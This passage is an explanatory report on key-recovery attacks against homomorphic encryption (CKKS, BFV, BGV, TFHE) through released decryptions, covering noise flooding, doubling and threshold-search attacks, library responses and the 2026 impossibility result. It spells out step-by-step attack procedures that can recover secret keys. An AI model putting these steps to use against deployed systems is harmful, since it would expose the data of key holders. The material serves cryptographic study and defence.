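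All four libraries ran with N = 2¹⁶, the largest dimension they supported, and with all 2¹⁵ slots full. Standard estimates put the security of the underlying LWE problem well above 256 bits at these settings, which are about as conservative as CKKS settings get in practice. The program computed three functions that machine-learning applications often need: the variance of a data set, and the logistic and exponential functions, which it approximated by polynomials of degree 5 and 10. Li and Micciancio made 100 runs for each setting and library.

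| Function | Inputs up to | Settings in which some runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1, 2, 4, … 512 | Initial Δ = 2⁵⁰ with inputs up to 64 or more |
| Logistic | 1 | HElib with initial Δ = 2⁴⁰ or 2⁵⁰ |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 8 (HElib: 1 only) | HElib with initial Δ = 2⁴⁰ or 2⁵⁰; the other three with Δ = 2⁵⁰ and inputs up to 8 |

In every other setting, the attack recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between several seconds and a minute on a desktop processor, mostly spent on key generation and the encrypted computation.

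The failures came from large plaintexts, because decoding and re-encoding no longer reproduced their coefficients exactly. For the variance computation with Δ = 2⁵⁰, the largest average encoding error in any library was 1.21 for inputs up to 64, then 5.41, 20.65 and 80.19 as the input range doubled each time. Computing a variance squares the data, so doubling the inputs roughly quadruples the size of the plaintext and the rounding error. HElib had more failures in the other two functions because it adjusts Δ automatically and usually picks a larger one.

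The attack recovered the key just as reliably when the degree rose from 5 to 10, even though the deeper computation adds multiplications and noise. Releasing results from a longer or more complicated program is therefore no safer, unless the program produces very large numbers.

More accurate software tended to make the attack easier. PALISADE decoded with extra precision, which improved its answers and slightly raised the attack's success rate. Li and Micciancio tested RNS-HEAAN, a faster variant of HEAAN, less extensively. It lost a few bits when it converted one number type to another, and the attack failed more often against it. When they repaired the conversion, the attack succeeded much more often.

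The experiments show that an attacker who has full slots, unrounded results and the matching ciphertexts can usually recover the secret key from ordinary CKKS computations within a minute, even at conservative security settings. These programs gave the attacker all three, so the experiments do not measure how often deployed systems expose them.

### What the libraries changed

Li and Micciancio told the developers of the four libraries about the attack in early October 2020, before publishing it, and later told the developers of Lattigo, a Go library. All of them confirmed that the attack worked. Before it became public, PALISADE's developers released version 1.10.6, which adds random noise to decrypted results. According to OpenFHE, Baiyu Li then tested the original attack on this version and found that it didn't work. Li and Micciancio also report that the attack no longer worked on the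 latest development version of HElib.

The projects chose different remedies. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues report in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that OpenFHE (PALISADE's successor), HElib and HEAAN use Gaussian noise, while Lattigo uses rounding. SEAL's developers added a warning against sharing decrypted CKKS results. The warning does not change the arithmetic, so a developer who overlooks it can still publish a result that gives away the key.

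As of mid-2026, the OpenFHE project considers its default configuration sufficient against passive attacks, but acknowledges that it does not provide provable IND-CPA-D security. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* state that this configuration tolerates at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and at least 10,000 in practical computations. The number is limited because someone who sees many decryptions of one ciphertext, each with fresh noise, can average away much of that noise. Developers can raise the limit when they compile the library, but lose about half a bit of precision each time they double it.

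For results that will be shared, OpenFHE offers a separate mode with two phases. The user first measures the noise of the intended computation, then runs it with a fresh key and much more added noise. According to an answer on the project's forum (*In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*), the default noise is about the same size as the noise already in the ciphertext and is a safeguard in case somebody shares a result by accident. The stronger mode adds noise some 30 bits larger, a factor of about a billion. Even this noise can be too small if the estimate behind it is wrong. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from implementations that relied on average-case noise estimates (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*).

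SEAL still leaves its users largely responsible for keeping released CKKS results from exposing the secret key. In the introduction to version 4.3, Microsoft recommends CKKS as by far the best choice for evaluating machine-learning models on encrypted data. Microsoft also warns there that most homomorphic schemes give weaker guarantees than traditional encryption, and tells anyone building production software to read a separate security file.

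*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default mode for its demonstrations and explicitly disclaims IND-CPA-D security. It advises anyone who releases results to a party that also sees the ciphertexts to use the stronger mode, configured for the exact computation and number of releases. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a system in which several organisations fine-tune a model together under CKKS, each participating client adds a random mask to its contribution to every decryption. The security proof holds only if these masks are large enough to hide the ciphertext's own noise.

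## Adding noise to CKKS results, and attacks when too little is added

The key holder can block the subtraction attack by adding fresh random noise r to each CKKS result before releasing it. The reader receives m + e + r. Subtracting this from b leaves a·s − r, which is an LWE equation with an unknown error instead of an exact equation. Cryptographers call the method noise flooding when r is much larger than e.

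An attacker who knows m still learns the sum e + r. If r is small, the attacker may be able to separate e from r, for instance by averaging several releases of the same ciphertext. How large r must be depends on the security level, the number of releases, and the largest value e can take. The bound on e is the hardest of these to establish, and the best-known attacks on flooded CKKS exploit mistakes in it.

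### Why larger noise hides the smaller

The security proof for exact schemes fails for plain CKKS because the values in the simulator's table lack the noise e. When flooding noise r is added to results, the simulator can add noise of the same size to its table value m and return m + r. If nobody can tell m + r from m + e + r, the proof works again, and the released result reveals nothing more than m would.

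Suppose e = 3 and r comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 3. Real answers centre on m + 3 and simulated ones on m. Someone shown a single answer can correctly guess whether it is real or simulated about 69 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 3,000, the success rate falls to about 50.02 percent.

### How much noise the theorem requires

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem using differential privacy, which adds enough noise to published statistics that they would look much the same with or without any one person's record. In CKKS, the noise should make the ideal message m and the actual decryption m + e look much the same, given that they differ by at most a known bound t.

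Li and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over values x drawn from P. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²). A method of adding noise is ρ-KL differentially private if the divergence between its output distributions is at most ρ for any two inputs at most t apart. Gaussian noise with σ = t/√(2ρ) achieves this.

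The theorem starts from a scheme with κ + 8 bits of IND-CPA security. If ρ is at most 2^(−κ−7)/q, the flooded scheme has κ bits of security in the q-IND-CPA-D game, where q is the number of releases (not the modulus). Substituting this ρ into the formula for σ gives

σ = 8 · √q · 2^(κ/2) · t.

CKKS needs a further factor of √N, where N is the number of coefficients in the key. The usual bound on CKKS noise and the proof measure the size of an error in different ways, and converting between them costs this factor:

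σ = 8 · √(qN) · 2^(κ/2) · t.

The exponent is κ/2 because the divergence is proportional to the square of t/σ. To make the divergence 2^κ times smaller, the key holder needs noise only 2^(κ/2) times larger.

### The cost in precision

Noise of size t already makes the lowest log₂ t bits of a result useless. Flooding makes another log₂(σ/t) bits useless, which for CKKS comes to

κ/2 + 3 + ½ log₂ q + ½ log₂ N.

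For κ = 128 and N = 2¹⁵, a single released result loses 64 + 3 + 7.5 = 74.5 bits of precision, or about 22 decimal digits. If the key holder plans for 10,000 releases, each result loses 81.1 bits, or about 24 digits, which is only 6.6 bits more than for a single release.

Li and colleagues also propose a weaker target that costs less. Cryptographers aim for 128 bits partly because computers and algorithms improve, but neither improvement helps an attacker extract information that the noise has statistically destroyed. Their (c, s)-security therefore allows two kinds of attacker. Either the ratio of running time to advantage is at least 2^c, or the advantage is at most 2^(−s), however long the attacker computes. The required noise then depends on s instead of c:

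| Statistical target s | Bits lost, 1 release | Bits lost, 10,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| 80 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 64 | 41.8 | 48.4 |
| 32 | 25.8 | 32.4 |

(These figures also use N = 2¹⁵. The first row differs slightly from the calculation above because the proof has different constants.)

For an attacker who always answers, the advantage in this definition is the square of the usual one, so at s = 64 such an attacker could win the game with probability up to ½ + 2⁻³³. Each new key gives the attacker another chance, so Li and colleagues advise a larger s for systems that will use many keys.

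Whether an application has room for this much noise depends on the library's precision and how much of it the application needs. If a library computes with 64 bits of precision and the application needs 32, at most 32 bits remain for the original noise and the flooding together. Li and colleagues conclude that this limits s to about 32 at best, which they consider too low for most uses. For machine-learning programs that need only 16 or 8 bits, they suggest s of about 64 or 80. The noise then fits for a single release, but with 10,000 releases the flooding alone slightly exceeds the 48 or 56 bits available. Libraries that compute with 128 bits, such as Lattigo and PALISADE, have room for the conservative setting.

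### Many releases, each chosen after the last

An attacker can choose each request after seeing the earlier answers, so the proof has to compare entire sequences of requests and answers. The obvious method bounds the attacker's chance of noticing each substituted answer and adds the bounds for all q answers. The total is q√N/(2γ), where γ = σ/t, so the noise would have to grow in proportion to q to keep the total fixed.

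Li and colleagues get a better result by adding up KL divergences. Each answer contributes at most N/(2γ²), whatever came before it, so q answers contribute at most qN/(2γ²). Pinsker's inequality bounds the statistical distance between two distributions by the square root of half their divergence. The attacker's chance of noticing any difference is therefore at most √(qN)/(2γ). Because the square root is taken only once, after the sum, 10,000 releases require 100 times more noise instead of 10,000 times more, which saves 6.6 bits of precision in every result.

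*Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* gives a version of this argument checked by the proof assistant Rocq. It proves that an attacker's probability of winning the IND-CPA-D game against the flooded scheme is at most the assumed bound for the IND-CPA game plus √(qN)/(2γ). With q = 10,000 releases and N = 2¹⁵, a ratio γ of 2⁴⁶ makes the added term about 2⁻³³.

Adaptivity was the hard part to formalize. A proof on paper can refer to "the attacker's next request", but in Rocq the attacker is an arbitrary program whose requests can occur anywhere and depend on everything it has seen. The developers therefore wrote a procedure that rewrites any attacker program so that its first q decryption requests can be identified, and proved that the rewriting does not change what the program does. They could then take these requests one at a time, applying the bound for a single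 answer to each.

The checked theorem rules out a mistake in the composition step, but it assumes that the noise bound t holds with certainty and that the underlying scheme is IND-CPA secure. The developers did not verify that CKKS meets these conditions or check any concrete parameters. The theorem does not protect a library that uses too small a value for t. The developers also relied heavily on AI assistance to write the proof. This is less worrying than it would be for ordinary code, because Rocq checks every inference, but people still have to read the definitions and assumptions.

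### What the size of the noise reveals

Li and colleagues also studied how far the flooding noise could be reduced. They gave an attack that guesses the secret bit in the IND-CPA-D game from the size of a single result. The attack works because multiplication scales the noise by the size of the messages.

1. The attacker requests encryptions of 60 pairs of messages. The left message is always 0, while the right one is a number B in 45 pairs and −B in the other 15.
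2. It has the evaluator form 30 products, each from two of these ciphertexts, and add them up. If the coin chose right, half of the products are B² and half are −B², so the correct sum is 0 on both sides and the challenger decrypts it.
3. A large result suggests that the coin chose right, because the nonzero messages magnified the noise.

The key holder can prevent this only by adding enough noise to cover the difference. Li and colleagues use this attack to derive a lower limit on flooding whose main term is κ/4 bits, while their theorem shows that κ/2 bits are sufficient. They leave open which figure is closer to the amount needed. In either case, the precision lost has to grow in proportion to the security level.

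The same effect defeats an efficient way of choosing t. PALISADE's developers noticed that if all messages are real numbers, the imaginary parts of the decrypted slots contain only noise. The library could therefore measure the noise in each ciphertext during decryption and add a matching amount. Li and colleagues tested this method with the function x₁² − x₂, which equals 0 for both the inputs (0, 0) and (100, 10,000). With 1,024 slots, the largest released error averaged about 0.0000001 for the first inputs and 0.00002 for the second, more than a hundred times as large. Because the added noise was proportional to the existing noise, it preserved the difference it was meant to hide. This attack reveals which messages someone encrypted, but not the key. Li and colleagues also proved that, for an artificial scheme, measuring noise this way can leak the key.

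A bound computed from the function alone avoids the problem, because it is the same for both sets of inputs.

### Worst-case bounds and average-case estimates

A worst-case bound comes from tracking the largest possible noise through every step of the computation. After adding a million ciphertexts, the bound is a million times the bound for a single ciphertext.

In practice, independent errors partly cancel. An average-case estimate treats the errors as independent and adds their variances, so the typical noise in a sum of a million ciphertexts is only about a thousand times the original. Using this figure for t saves about 10 bits of precision, and more in longer computations. The estimate is usually accurate when the errors really are independent.

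Guo and colleagues showed how to make them as dependent as possible. Their attacker takes one encryption of 0, with noise e, and adds it to itself until it has k copies. The noise in the sum is exactly k·e, while the average-case estimate grows only by a factor of √k. Dividing the released value by k gives

e + r/k.

Since r is proportional to √k, the second term shrinks as k grows. Suppose e is 3, the estimate for one copy is also 3, and the key holder floods with 1,000 times the estimated noise. For k = 10¹², the estimate is 3 million and r has a standard deviation of 3 billion, while the real noise in the sum is 3 trillion. The attacker divides by k to get 3, with a typical error of 0.003, and rounds to the nearest whole number to recover e. Subtracting e from the original ciphertext's b leaves an exact equation for the key.

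The attacker can add the sum to itself repeatedly, doubling k each time, so 40 additions are enough instead of a trillion. The same doubling also helps attackers cause decryption failures in exact schemes. Every ciphertext comes from honest encryption and evaluation, as the IND-CPA-D game requires.

### Which libraries fell, and after how many decryptions

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on OpenFHE's stronger mode, which uses Li and colleagues' formula for the flooding noise but estimates the existing noise with a trial run. They used N = 2¹⁴, a statistical parameter of 30 and flooding noise set for a single release. The key holder and the attacker ran the same function, so the attack did not depend on deceiving the key holder about the computation. OpenFHE's estimate of the noise in the sum was still close to √k times the noise of a fresh ciphertext.

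With k = 2⁵⁷, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs, using one decryption in each. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds on a desktop computer, and calculating the key took about a minute. The noise grew so large that Guo and colleagues had to compile OpenFHE for 128-bit arithmetic instead of the default 64-bit. They also found that OpenFHE underestimated the noise of a fresh ciphertext by a factor of about 1.4, apparently because of a bug, but the attack doesn't depend on this underestimate.

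Raising the statistical parameter does not solve the problem, because the attacker needs only one more doubling for each additional bit, until the modulus has no room left for the noise.

In a second experiment, the key holder measured the noise for 15 additions, and the attacker then computed the sum of 2⁴⁵ copies. One decryption was again enough to recover the secret key. Here the noise estimate was wrong because the attacker ran a different computation from the one measured. A key holder could prevent this by accepting only computations declared in advance.

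HElib resisted the doubling attack. It keeps a worst-case bound for each ciphertext, so its added noise grows in proportion to k, and dividing by k only returns the noise to its original size. But HElib also has a function that lets developers adjust the bound by hand when experiments suggest it is too high. Guo and colleagues warn that replacing the worst-case bound with a measured one could make the attack possible again.

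By default, HElib adds noise only about as large as the bound, far less than the theorem requires. To prevent averaging, it derives the noise from the ciphertext and the secret key, so decrypting the same ciphertext twice gives the same answer. Guo and colleagues got around this by multiplying one ciphertext by many different integers i and requesting the decryption of each product. Each product receives its own noise, and dividing its decryption by i gives a new approximation of e. The accuracy of the average improves with the square root of the number of approximations, as it would with fresh noise.

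At N = 2¹³, an attacker needs about two million results to reduce the typical remaining error in a coefficient to just below 1, and can then begin to recover the key. Guo and colleagues therefore regard HElib as safe from key recovery, provided that the worst-case bounds stay in place. This assumes that nobody releases millions of results under one key. It also doesn't mean that HElib is IND-CPA-D secure, because its default noise is too small for that.

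### Average-case flooding when nobody chooses the inputs

Worst-case bounds combined with the full flooding formula leave little precision for many applications. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues therefore asked, in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, how much security average-case flooding provides if attackers cannot arrange correlated inputs. Their semi-honest attacker obtains everything an honest participant saw, but only after the computation has finished. Every input is a fresh, independent encryption, and nobody uses the same ciphertext in two evaluations.

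This attacker is weaker than the one in the IND-CPA-D game because it cannot choose computations based on earlier results, but stronger in that it also sees the randomness the honest participant used for encryption. Both restrictions on the inputs are necessary. If the attacker could reuse a ciphertext, it could add that ciphertext to itself, as Guo and colleagues did. If it could choose the inputs after encryption, it could encrypt many messages and compute only on the ciphertexts with the largest errors.

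Bergamaschi and colleagues considered fresh ciphertexts and two classes of computation built from independent parts. They added noise with x times the average-case variance of the noise already present, which reduces precision by ½ log₂(x + 1) bits. The loss is half a bit at x = 1, 3.3 bits at x = 100, and 6.6 bits at x = 10,000. The provably secure setting for 10,000 releases loses 81 bits, measured from a worst-case noise bound that is itself higher than the average-case noise.

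Each release gives their attacker a noisy linear equation in the key and the error from key generation. As equations accumulate, the range of likely values for each unknown narrows, until the attacker can guess the value by rounding to the nearest whole number. Once the attacker has correctly guessed N of the 2N unknowns, they can compute the rest from the public key. At x = 1 and x = 100, this guessing attack becomes feasible after at most about 100,000 decryptions for every parameter set and type of computation they examined. When x equals the number of releases, guessing no longer works, and the additional equations help only lattice reduction (a general method of attacking LWE).

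These figures are estimates, because running the calculation directly would take too much computation. Even with N = 256 and 16 releases, one step took about a week on a supercomputer, so Bergamaschi and colleagues derived formulas for the expected result and checked them on small cases. The estimates cover only known attacks. They can help a key holder decide when to change keys, but they do not prove that any number of releases is safe. Bergamaschi and colleagues decline to recommend a particular noise level. Their analysis also applies to systems in which several key holders release partial decryptions, which contain the same kind of noise.

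The findings of Guo and colleagues and of Bergamaschi and colleagues are consistent, because the average-case estimate fails when the attacker chooses what to add together but is adequate when something outside the encryption prevents this. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest preventing it with cryptographic proofs of correct computation or protected hardware, but leave the implementation to others. Even with these safeguards, a computation in rounds would not fit their model if people choose each new input after reading the previous result. The theorem with a worst-case bound is the relevant guarantee for such a system.

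Other cryptographers are looking for security proofs that require less noise. If an attacker has noisy equations about the key, recovering it becomes a HintLWE problem, a variant of LWE in which the attacker receives hints about the secret. Ogilvie (2025) bases security proofs for approximate schemes on this variant in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*.

### Rounding off the noisy digits

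The key holder can also try to remove the error instead of masking it with noise. Li and Micciancio suggested making CKKS exact as an alternative to flooding. Nürnberger (2024), in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, presented a truncated version of CKKS that rounds off the bits affected by the error. If the rounded result always equals the rounded ideal value, the simulator can again answer from its table without adding noise.

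Rounding alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a library rounds to whole numbers and the noise is 0.01. An ideal result of 8.2 rounds to 8 with or without the noise, but 8.499 rounds to 8 without it and 9 with it, so the released value reveals something about e. If the result is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance of such a change is the size of the noise divided by the rounding step. Rounding off 20 bits more than the noise occupies reduces that chance to about one in a million. However, an attacker who chooses the inputs can aim for results near a rounding boundary.

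A secure version therefore has to keep the ideal results away from the boundaries, for example by allowing only values on a coarse grid. Nürnberger reports that truncated CKKS can achieve q-IND-CPA-D security without losing much efficiency. Like any exact scheme, truncated CKKS depends on noise almost never causing a wrong rounding, so a key holder who rounds still needs a noise bound that holds for every computation an attacker might choose.

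## Key recovery from BFV and BGV by growing the noise

BFV and BGV round the noise away, so an attacker learns nothing new about the key from a correct result but can learn something from a wrong one. According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), cryptographers believed until recently that only approximate schemes leaked their keys through honestly computed results. In 2024, two groups showed that an attacker on an exact scheme can add a ciphertext to itself until a rounding failure is certain, rather than wait for a rare one.

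Both attacks obey the rules of the IND-CPA-D game. The attacker starts with encryptions of 0 and only adds them, so the correct result is always 0 and the challenger agrees to decrypt the resulting ciphertext.

### Moving the noise into the message

In the first example in this report, q = 1000, Δ = 100 and the key is (2, 5). An encryption of 0 with a = (417, 268) and a noise of 3 has b = 177. The attacker adds up 100 copies of it, which multiplies every entry by 100 and gives ((700, 800), 700). To decrypt this, the key holder computes 700 − 5400, which is 300 modulo 1000, then divides by Δ and rounds to get the message 3.

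A hundred zeros should add up to 0, but the key holder has released the noise of the original ciphertext. The attacker subtracts this noise, 3, from 177 to get an exact equation for the key, 417s₁ + 268s₂ = 174. The sum takes only six doublings and two further additions, because 100 = 64 + 32 + 4.

Cheon, Choe, Passelègue, Stehlé and Suvanto, who also devised the attack with OR and AND gates, adapted this method from the one that Guo and colleagues used against flooded CKKS. In their example for OpenFHE, each polynomial has N = 4,096 coefficients and q is about 2⁶⁰. Each coefficient of the message is a number modulo t = 2¹⁶ + 1, the plaintext modulus, and Δ is q/t rounded down, or just under 2⁴⁴. The attacker doubles an encryption of 0 44 times. Decryption multiplies the resulting noise by t/q and rounds, so for q = 2⁶⁰ each coefficient comes out as

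(2¹⁶ + 1) · 2⁴⁴ · e / 2⁶⁰ = e + e/2¹⁶, rounded to the nearest whole number.

This equals e as long as |e| < 2¹⁵. The noise in a fresh ciphertext at these settings is typically a few hundred, well below that limit. One decryption reveals the noise in all 4,096 coefficients, including its sign. The attacker subtracts the noise from b and solves for the key as in the attack on CKKS.

A key holder who relies on an average-case estimate would not foresee the failure, for the same reason as in the attack on flooded CKKS. With fresh noise of about 2⁸, the estimate predicts noise of 2³⁰ in the sum of 2⁴⁴ copies, about 8,000 times below the 2⁴³ level at which rounding fails. The real noise is 2⁵², about 500 times above that level. A library that chooses q from the average-case estimate therefore accepts a computation that is certain to fail.

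A key holder who expected 0 might be suspicious of a list of 4,096 small random numbers. The attacker can disguise them by adding the enlarged ciphertext to an encryption of a message m that it already knows. The released value is then m + e, and the attacker subtracts m to get e.

The plaintext modulus must be large enough to hold the noise. If messages are single bits, a decrypted coefficient is 0 or 1, so it cannot represent a noise of 236.

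### Searching for the multiple that fails

*On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes* (Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that works even with one-bit messages. The attacker only needs to know whether each result is still 0.

Let t = 2 and q = 1024. The message 1 is encoded as 512, so an encryption of 0 decrypts correctly as long as its noise is below 256 in absolute value. The attacker has an encryption of 0 whose noise is 9, but does not know the noise value.

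1. The attacker doubles the ciphertext repeatedly and has each result decrypted. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 copies, the noise is 18, 36, 72 and 144, and the result is 0. With 32 copies the noise is 288, and the result is 1.
2. It then searches between 16 and 32 by halving the range. The results for 24 and 28 copies are 0, while those for 30 and 29 copies are 1. The attacker builds these multiples from the doublings it has saved, for instance 28 = 16 + 8 + 4.
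3. Since 28 copies decrypt correctly and 29 do not, the size of the noise is at least 256/29, or 8.83, and less than 256/28, or 9.14. The only whole number in this range is 9.

The search took nine decryptions. It always finds the exact size of the noise if the noise is below √(q/2t), which is 16 in the example. A large q makes the measurement finer because the attacker can add more copies before decryption fails, so the search almost always succeeds for typical BFV and BGV settings. TFHE uses a smaller modulus and larger noise. With q = 2³² and noise of about 2¹⁷, Checri and colleagues could determine the noise in only about 23 percent of ciphertexts, but the attacker can discard the others and ask for more.

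The search does not reveal the sign, because a noise of −9 causes a failure at the same multiple. To learn whether two ciphertexts have noise of the same sign, the attacker adds the largest multiple of each that still decrypts correctly. If the noise in a second ciphertext has size 5, its largest safe multiple is 51, with noise of size 255. If the signs agree, 252 and 255 add up to 507 and the sum decrypts to 1. If the signs differ, the noises nearly cancel and the sum decrypts to 0.

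The attacker keeps the ciphertexts whose noise has the same sign as the first one's, until it has one for each entry of the key. It then solves the equations twice, once with all the noise positive and once with all of it negative. One solution is the key, and the attacker can recognize it by decrypting a few new encryptions of 0. Sometimes a ciphertext's noise is exactly 0. Decryption then never fails, however often the attacker doubles the ciphertext, and the ciphertext gives an exact equation immediately.

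A BFV or BGV ciphertext consists of polynomials, but the attacker can follow a single coefficient and ignore the rest. In BGV, the noise sits above the message, and decryption fails when the noise grows large enough to wrap around the modulus. The attacker can search for that point in the same way.

### Tests on the libraries

Checri and colleagues ran the threshold search on a laptop against several parameter sets in each library. These are some of the results:

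| Library and scheme | Estimated security (bits) | Entries in the key | Encryptions | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 227 | 4,096 | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| SEAL, BGV | 227 | 4,096 | 8,183 | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 | 16,384 | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 256 | 16,384 | 32,779 | 3,475,514 | 68 min 50 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 217 | 4,096 | 7,983 | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
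| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 | 1,024 | 5,608 | 223,098 | 0.4 s |

The security estimates are for the LWE problem without any decrypted results. For BFV and BGV, the attacker needed about twice as many ciphertexts as the key has entries, because roughly half had noise of the wrong sign. The attack requires only additions without bootstrapping, which TFHElib, the original TFHE library, allows.

The attack programs stop when they have enough equations. Checri and colleagues considered this sufficient because the rest is standard linear algebra. They checked the equations by modifying the libraries to print the true noise, which the attack did not use.

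With larger parameters in Lattigo, the search left two possible values for the noise instead of one, apparently because the library's decryption was slightly inaccurate. Checri and colleagues noticed that the lower value was always right when the noise was negative and the upper one when it was positive. The attacker already solves one system for each sign, so they only need to use the lower values in the negative system and the upper values in the positive one.

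A key holder who releases only a few thousand results under one key would be safe from these runs, which needed hundreds of thousands or millions of decryptions. That limit would not stop the doubling attack, which can succeed after a single release.

The attacker also has to be able to choose the sums. Checri and colleagues mention a server that combines encrypted contributions to a machine-learning model and later sees the published model. This server has both the ciphertexts and the decrypted values, like the attacker in the game. But to attack, it would have to add up copies of one ciphertext instead of the participants' contributions, so the danger depends on whether anyone checks what it computes.

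### Why HElib resisted

The threshold search failed against HElib's implementation of BGV. Before decrypting, HElib compares the noise bound it keeps for each ciphertext with the modulus. If the bound is too high for a reliable result, decryption stops with a warning and returns no value.

Suppose a library applied such a check in the example with q = 1024, with a bound of 20 on fresh noise. For 12 copies the bound is 240, so the library decrypts, but for 13 copies it is 260, which is over the limit of 256, so the library refuses. The attacker therefore never sees the failure at 29 copies. The correct result for 12 copies shows only that the fresh noise is at most 21, which the attacker already knew. The refusal at 13 copies doesn't help either, because it depends on the number of copies and not on the actual noise.

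The same check blocks the doubling attack, provided the bound doubles whenever someone adds a ciphertext to itself. If the library used an average-case rule and multiplied the bound by only √2, the check would come too late.

HElib's protection does not provably achieve IND-CPA-D security. Its bounds hold only with high probability, and the chance of failure is small but not negligible. Checri and colleagues also left open whether an attacker could narrow down the noise without determining it exactly, which would still weaken the encryption.

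### What a reliable noise limit costs

Raising q alone does not stop either attack. The attacker needs only about one more doubling for each extra bit in q, and the attack on OpenFHE's BFV succeeded with a 120-bit modulus. The key holder needs a rule that blocks ciphertexts with too much noise, and a modulus large enough that legitimate computations stay within the limit.

Checri and colleagues propose a stricter version of HElib's check, which they call Monitor&Block. The developer first calculates a noise budget B, the standard deviation of the noise after the intended computation. The library tracks the noise in every ciphertext and refuses to decrypt any that exceeds the budget. To keep the probability of a wrong result below 2⁻¹²⁸ for ciphertexts within the budget, the developer chooses q so that

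q/(2t) ≥ 2⁶⁴ · B.

The factor 2⁶⁴ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, under which a random quantity is more than k standard deviations from its average with probability at most 1/k². This bound is very conservative because it holds for every distribution. If the noise were known to be Gaussian, about 13 standard deviations would be enough, so a sharper analysis could reduce the factor.

Checri and colleagues compared OpenFHE's usual BFV settings with settings that meet this condition, using t = 65,537 and a target of 128-bit security. They timed 10,000 multiplications for each setting. Depth is the number of successive multiplications.

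| Depth | Usual q (bits) and N | Required q (bits) and N | Multiplication time compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120; 8,192 | 131; 8,192 | 1.09 times |
| 3 | 180; 8,192 | 237; 16,384 | 2.96 times |
| 4 | 240; 16,384 | 289; 16,384 | 1.35 times |
| 7 | 300; 16,384 | 444; 16,384 | 1.66 times |
| 9 | 360; 16,384 | 570; 32,768 | 3.93 times |

A larger modulus makes the LWE problem easier unless N grows too, and N has to be a power of two. The running time therefore jumps whenever the larger modulus forces N to double. At depth 4, N stays the same and a multiplication takes 33.4 milliseconds instead of 24.6. Tracking the noise adds almost no time.

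The key holder could also flood BFV and BGV results with noise before rounding, as key holders do when they decrypt jointly. Checri and colleagues' measurements suggest that blocking adds less overhead than flooding when there is only one key holder.

### Unlimited addition and the 2026 impossibility result

*Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* (Checri, Clet and colleagues, 2026) showed that no choice of parameters can make a scheme IND-CPA-D secure if the evaluator can add encrypted messages with a linear operation on the ciphertexts, such as adding them entry by entry. The basic versions of BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE meet this condition if they allow additions without immediate bootstrapping. Some schemes that do not rely on LWE also meet it.

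A small example shows how linear addition lets an attacker win the game. Let q = 97 and the key be the single number 5. Messages are bits, and 1 is encoded as 48. The attacker asks for two encryptions of 0 and receives (7, 36) and (3, 17), which have noise 1 and 2. It then submits the pair (0, 1) and receives (10, 2). The challenger will not decrypt this ciphertext because the left and right messages differ.

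The attacker now looks for a combination of the two encryptions of 0 that equals (10, 2). It solves two linear equations modulo 97 and finds that it needs 59 copies of the first and 92 of the second:

59 · 7 + 92 · 3 = 689 = 10 (mod 97)

59 · 36 + 92 · 17 = 3688 = 2 (mod 97)

The attacker has the evaluator compute this sum. The correct result is 0 on both sides of the table, so the challenger agrees to decrypt it. But the sum is identical to the ciphertext that the challenger refused to decrypt. Decryption computes 2 − 50, which is 49 modulo 97. This is closest to 48, so the result is 1, and the attacker learns that the coin flip selected the right side of the table.

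With a longer key, the attacker needs more encryptions of 0, usually one more than the key has entries. It can then build any ciphertext, including one that honest computation would not produce, and have it decrypted as a sum of zeros. The IND-CPA-D game lets the attacker decrypt only honestly computed ciphertexts, but linear addition makes this restriction useless. Checri, Clet and colleagues prove that, for schemes in this class, any attack that requires decrypting ciphertexts of the attacker's choice can be turned into an IND-CPA-D attack.

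Checri, Clet and colleagues also show that Dynamic Error Estimation, which matches the flooding noise to the noise measured in each ciphertext, cannot make any natural LWE-based scheme IND-CPA-D secure. They attacked DE-CKKS, a CKKS variant that OpenFHE supports, and recovered the full key within hours on an ordinary laptop.

The impossibility result covers schemes in which the evaluator can add freely and the key holder decrypts every result. BFV with Monitor&Block is not such a scheme, so the result does not contradict the claim that blocking makes BFV secure. Under Monitor&Block, the sum of 59 and 92 copies would far exceed the noise limit, and the key holder would not decrypt it. The library has to record how each ciphertext was produced, so it can treat two ciphertexts made of the same numbers differently. For example, (10, 2) would be acceptable as a fresh encryption but not as a sum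 of 151 ciphertexts. The noise record must therefore be reliable, because an evaluator who could replace it with the record of a fresh ciphertext would bypass the check.

Three of the researchers behind the impossibility result had worked on a secure version of BFV shortly before. *Achieving CPAD security for BFV* (Bultel, Checri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tracks which ciphertexts depend on one another and switches between average-case and worst-case noise rules accordingly. The method also adds noise before release and chooses the parameters automatically, so users do not have to enforce the limits on computation by hand.

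Checri, Clet and colleagues (2025) obtained related guarantees for LWE-based schemes that support only addition. They restricted the attacker in other ways: it either had to fix its requests in advance, so it could not adapt them to earlier results, or could receive only a limited number of ciphertexts.

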